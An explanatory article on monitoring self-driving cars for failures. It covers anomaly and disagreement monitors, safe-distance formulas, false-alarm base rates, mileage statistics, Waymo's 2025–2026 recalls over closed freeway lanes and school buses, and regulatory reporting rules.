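A monitor needs a signal that it can compute while the car is moving, such as how unfamiliar the camera images are. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presents SelfOracle, which measures this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on images of ordinary driving, so it rebuilds a clear road well and a road in heavy snow badly. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the differences measured on normal driving images and picking a value that few such images would exceed.

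The SelfOracle monitor was tested in a simulator, with networks that steered a car around a track while the weather and light changed. It predicted 77% of the failures, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead. At 15 m/s, a car travels 90 metres in six seconds, which is plenty of room to stop behind a broken-down van. But the test suited this kind of monitor, because the conditions that made the car fail also made the images look strange.

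Disagreement between networks can also warn of failure. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) ran several separately trained copies of a steering network and treated a wide spread in their outputs as a warning. In the same simulator, this method caught most failures with no false alarms. That is encouraging, but a short test can't show how rare false alarms would be over millions of miles.

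In 2026 work by Cercola and colleagues, a simple classifier found obstacles in Alpamayo-1.5's internal data that the planned path often did not account for. A monitor could compare the two more directly by running such a classifier continuously and raising an alarm if it detects an obstacle in the path and the planner does not slow down.

A monitor can also check the distance to other vehicles. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the supplier Mobileye published a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle:

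*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*b*ₗ)

The car behind travels at *v*, may accelerate at *a* during its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at *b*. The vehicle ahead travels at *v*ₗ and brakes at *b*ₗ. For a stationary van, the last term is zero. With *v* = 15 m/s, *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 6 m/s², the safe gap is about 29 metres. In the original example the van was 30 metres away, so this monitor would raise an alarm almost at once.

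Each signal leaves a different gap, and unplanned emergent behaviour often falls into one:

| Signal | What it can catch at the van | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A van lying on its side | Two functions that conflict in front of an ordinary van |
| Disagreement | Lidar reports the van and the camera does not | A mistake that all the compared parts share |
| Broken safety distance | The car is too close to stop comfortably | A van that perception never reported |
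| Repeated changes of plan | The car keeps starting to pass and cancelling | A steady decision that is wrong |

How often a car changes its planned path deserves more attention than it gets, since a car that changes its plan four times in three seconds may well have two functions working against each other. This signal is also easy to monitor, because the software already produces the plans.

An alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response to it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that prepares responses in advance. Because a vision-language model is too slow to consult in an emergency, the system uses one during normal operation to identify places where the robot could go and what might be dangerous there. When a monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner steers the robot towards one of those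 places. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a small drone, so its value in dense traffic is unknown.

### Why most alarms are false

Failures are so rare that even a good monitor will mostly be wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 77% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless intervals, and one interval in 100,000 leads to a failure. In 100,000 intervals it will give 0.77 correct alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

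*cp*/(*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.0000077/(0.0000077 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.00077

where *c* is the share of failures caught, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the probability of a failure. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is right.

A monitor that wrongly flags about 1% of one-second intervals would give a car a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds. The car can't brake hard for each one. It also can't refer each one to a person, because a fleet of 4,000 cars would send about 40 requests per second, far too many for Waymo's roughly 70 remote staff.

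A better threshold alone is unlikely to reduce false alarms enough. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 77% of failures, the monitor could give only about eight false alarms per million intervals. Developers can instead require two monitors to agree before an alarm is raised. If each performs as described above and their errors are independent, together they catch 59% of failures and give 100 false alarms per million intervals, so about one alarm in 18 is correct. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the same bank of fog can trigger false alarms in both.

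Running the monitor only when danger is likely also helps. If one in 1,000 intervals with a short time to collision leads to a failure, about one in 14 of the original monitor's alarms is correct. However, the monitor gives no alarm when the car hasn't detected the obstacle and therefore calculates no time to collision.

The car's response should depend on how reliable the alarm is. If only one alarm in 1,300 is correct, the car can still save a recording. If one in 14 is correct, it might slow down slightly, but emergency braking requires much better evidence.

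### What a fleet can record

False alarms are a problem even when a monitor only saves recordings. If each car had one false alarm every 100 seconds, 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would save about 1.4 million clips a day. Developers therefore rank the clips and review only the most suspicious ones.

Most companies also set triggers that save the seconds before and after an event, for example hard braking, contact with an object, a very short time to collision or a request for remote help. Each trigger is designed to catch a problem that somebody expected. A car that rolls smoothly past a stopped school bus may not set off any of them. To find such behaviour, developers have to record every encounter of a certain kind, such as every stopped school bus, even if nothing seemed to go wrong. They should also review some drives at random. If a car does something strange once in every 1,000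 encounters on average, reviewers who watch 3,000 random encounters have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Silent running, or shadow mode, lets developers try new software in traffic without giving it control. The new version receives the same live sensor data as the old one, and the car records moments when their decisions differ. If the old version waits behind a van and the new one would pull out, an engineer can review the scene before any car behaves that way. As with replay, the comparison is valid for only a few seconds because the new version never moves the car. Shadow mode therefore misses much of the emergent behaviour that closed-loop simulation can find.

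Near misses show a change sooner than crashes do because they are more frequent. Suppose a fleet normally has one crash and 50 near misses a month, and an update doubles both rates. Even without the update, the fleet would have two or more crashes in about a quarter of months, but it would almost never have 100 near misses. However, an update can also change how often a near miss becomes a crash. If a car drives more assertively and other drivers brake to avoid it, near misses may rise a lot and crashes only slightly.

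A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether an assumption of the safety argument still holds. For the van and the earlier cases, developers might choose these, with invented thresholds:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perception detects stopped vehicles early enough | Share first reported less than 50 metres away | 0.1% |
| Remote staff answer quickly | Waiting time that 99% of requests stay below | 20 seconds |
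| Cars stay out of closed freeway lanes | Closures entered per million freeway miles | 1 |

If the fleet drives two million freeway miles a month, the last threshold allows an average of two entries a month. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 200, so a company that saw seven should assume that something is wrong. The indicator counts closures instead of cars because seven cars with the same software that enter one closure may all be repeating the same error.

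### How many miles are enough

Driving many miles without an event is evidence that the event is rare. If it happens at an average rate *λ* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). This falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without an event, developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND worked out what this means for cars in *Driving to Safety*:

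| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

It would take 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Large fleets have made part of this easier. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles provide considerable evidence about injuries, but still little about deaths.

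Those miles come from many versions of the software, and each update can introduce an unplanned interaction. At Waymo's late-2025 pace of two million miles a week, a version in service for six weeks covers 12 million miles. If a dangerous behaviour never appears in that time, its rate is probably below one in 4 million miles, but it could still occur almost once every two weeks. Developers can use miles from earlier versions as evidence only if they have reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

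Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring a behaviour that occurs only in specific situations. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, a fleet must pass about 3,000 closures without entering one, however many miles that takes.

All of this concerns events that somebody counts. For new kinds of event, developers can return to the Good-Turing estimate, which in the earlier example put the share of situations of an unrecorded type at about 3%. A related formula predicts how many new types a further batch will bring. If the batch is *t* times as large as the existing data, and *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ types have appeared once, twice and three times, the expected number is

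*n*₁*t* − *n*₂*t*² + *n*₃*t*³ − …

With 10,000 situations on record and *n*₁ = 300, *n*₂ = 120 and *n*₃ = 65, the next 1,000 should contain about 29 new types. If they contain 60, the traffic, the service area or the way engineers sort the events has probably changed. The formula becomes unreliable once the new batch is larger than the old data, and it applies to the car's responses only while the software stays the same.

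### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed, and they did so again after each of three attempts to prevent it.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has operational measures in place for closures |
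| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating scope to keep cars away from closures |
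| 9 November | Three cars drive through coned-off roadworks |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, without a final fix |

The events up to June come from the amended recall report of 2 July that NHTSA published. That report dates the return to the freeways to 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts it in July. The autumn counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which takes them from the new recall documents. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) is the source for the change of operating scope three days before the last entries.

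California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its ban on three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and one that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco the next day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market on the day of the ban. The new recall covers 4,488 cars, and Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury.

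Nobody has shown that this behaviour was emergent. The six entries in Phoenix were plainly due to a functional insufficiency, because Waymo states in its chronology that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the seven in the Bay Area, Waymo's "and/or" leaves open whether wrong priorities, failed recognition or both were to blame. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that his car sped up in May despite construction signs and lights, but his account does not settle the question. The car might have failed to recognise the zone, or it might have been avoiding something it had classified as more dangerous.

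The June update changed both recognition and priorities, so its effect doesn't identify the cause either. Waymo could identify it by replaying the 18 May scenes in closed-loop simulation with one half of the update at a time. If the new priorities kept the cars out without the better recognition, two functions had been in conflict and the case for emergence would be good. If only the better recognition helped, the cause would be another plain insufficiency. Until Waymo publishes such a test, emergence is possible for seven of the 13 spring entries and unsupported for the other six. The causes of the autumn entries are not public.

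### What the June fix missed

The filings list what the fix contained but do not describe how Waymo validated it. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority relative to other hazards. When it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, it slows the car down and responds better to emergency vehicles. Outside the software, Waymo improved its identification of planned closures and enabled more remote assistance.

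Two of these safeguards, slowing down and responding better to the police, work only if the car detects a possible construction zone, so a single failure to detect one disables both. Testing each safeguard only in scenes where the car recognises the zone would not reveal this dependence.

The incident of 6 November exposed a related gap. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the highway patrol sometimes creates a "traffic break" by weaving a car with flashing lights slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass. According to Rivers, the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Nobody has reported a construction zone there, so the improved response to emergency vehicles may not have applied. A list of planned closures can't include a traffic break either. The June recall concerned construction zones, while the new one refers to closed freeway lanes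 in general, which suggests that Waymo now considers its earlier definition too narrow.

The timing of the autumn entries also makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Waymo's count starts on 1 October. If there were no entries in the 98 days after the return to the freeways, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about one every 33 days. Then eight cars entered closed lanes within 37 days. Three of them entered the same closure, so there were at most six separate closures, or one every six days. That is still about five times the upper limit.

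Something had probably changed by October. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September, so its cars may have met more closures or unfamiliar ones. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth generation of its driving system, while the November recall also includes the sixth. A later software release could also have weakened the fix. Each of these would be a reason to repeat the validation, because the tests the fix passed in June did not cover the fleet as it was in October.

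Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May, and three entered one closure on 5 November. Blocking a stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet after the first confirmed entry might have kept some of the later cars out. How many depends on the time between entries, which Waymo has not published. Waymo would also have to notice the first entry quickly. A car that does not recognise the closure won't report it, but a passenger might, as Slade's account suggests.

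The operating restriction of 6 November had the same weakness, because it could keep cars away only from closures the company knew about. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off roadworks. California will lift the ban once Waymo has shown that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. This condition is sensible because it concerns what the car does when the map is wrong.

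### The school-bus recall

The evidence for an interaction is much better in the school-bus recall of December 2025. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the updated software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on to clear the way.

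Waymo states that the feature was present before the August release but that the behaviour appeared only with that release. Getting out of a bus's way is reasonable, and nothing suggests that the new prediction method was faulty in general. Cars drove past school buses only when the feature was combined with the new method. No component was reported to be outside its specification, and Waymo had surely not accepted the result, so under the three-question test this appears to be unplanned emergent behaviour. The evidence is Waymo's own account, without published test results, but that account is the clearest admission of such an interaction in the recalls discussed here.

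The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past. Field monitoring picked it up although police had not issued a citation. In October engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October a committee decided to send out a correction outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Police issued 12 citations linked to the behaviour in that time.

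Silent running could have revealed the problem earlier. The old software would have stayed put at a stopped bus, while the new version would have moved off. This difference would have shown up within the few seconds for which such a comparison is valid. The recall report does not mention whether Waymo ran this comparison. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media coverage. It inferred from Waymo's mileage that earlier incidents were likely, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

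The correction made the car prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. This addresses the interaction directly, but cars continued to pass school buses. On 1 December, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, school district police told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo*, 2025). NHTSA opened its query because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The query is dated 6 November 2026 in the agency's database.

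The interaction was probably not the only cause. Atlanta's school district had counted six violations since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't explain any that happened before it. The incident of 12 January 2026 had a different cause, because a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus was not signalling. Changing the car's priorities would not have prevented that error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers also failed to stop.

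A correction for one cause can pass all its tests while the behaviour continues for other reasons. To detect this, the indicator has to measure the outcome, which here is the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass, whatever the cause. The Straits Times reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations count only the violations that police learn about and pursue. A rate per thousand encounters with a stopped bus would be much stronger evidence.

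Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one for closed freeway lanes. A car had followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection, briefly lost sight of the officer and then collided with something. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives no details of the collision. Monitoring led to a repair only after this crash, and Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

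### What companies have to report

Outsiders depend on reporting rules to learn about such behaviour, and most of these rules concern crashes or defects. In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes in which an ADS was active. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days, and lesser ones monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must also file a recall report within five working days.

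The crash order does not cover a car that drives through a construction zone without touching anything. The public got a full count of the 11 autumn entries into such zones only from the recall. The recall form has a field for the cause, but Waymo left it blank in the school-bus, flood and June freeway reports.

California has gone further. Since 1 July 2026, police there have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the operator when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Repeated or severe cases can lead to escalating penalties, up to loss of the permit. According to Sierra Daily News, the DMV's new rules also require broader data reporting, and emergency officials can declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. Reports from the public are a poor substitute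 for mandatory reporting. According to a California State Assembly paper, the known cases of robotaxis stopping unexpectedly are probably a fraction of the total, partly because many happen late at night when few people are around.

European and UN rules put more weight on problems that have not yet caused a crash. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and to report critical incidents, including collisions and potential safety-relevant gaps, to the approval authority. Monitoring and reporting in service are also central to the UN's work on a general regulation for ADSs. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences, sooner if they need a remedy and in regular summaries otherwise. These reports go to authorities, so researchers and other road users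 may never see them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information. It also creates inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, and requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and publish a report every year. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, after smaller pilot services. If the inspectors get access to software logs and can request replays, they could establish whether an interaction was necessary for a failure. In American recall reports, that judgement has so far been left to the manufacturer.
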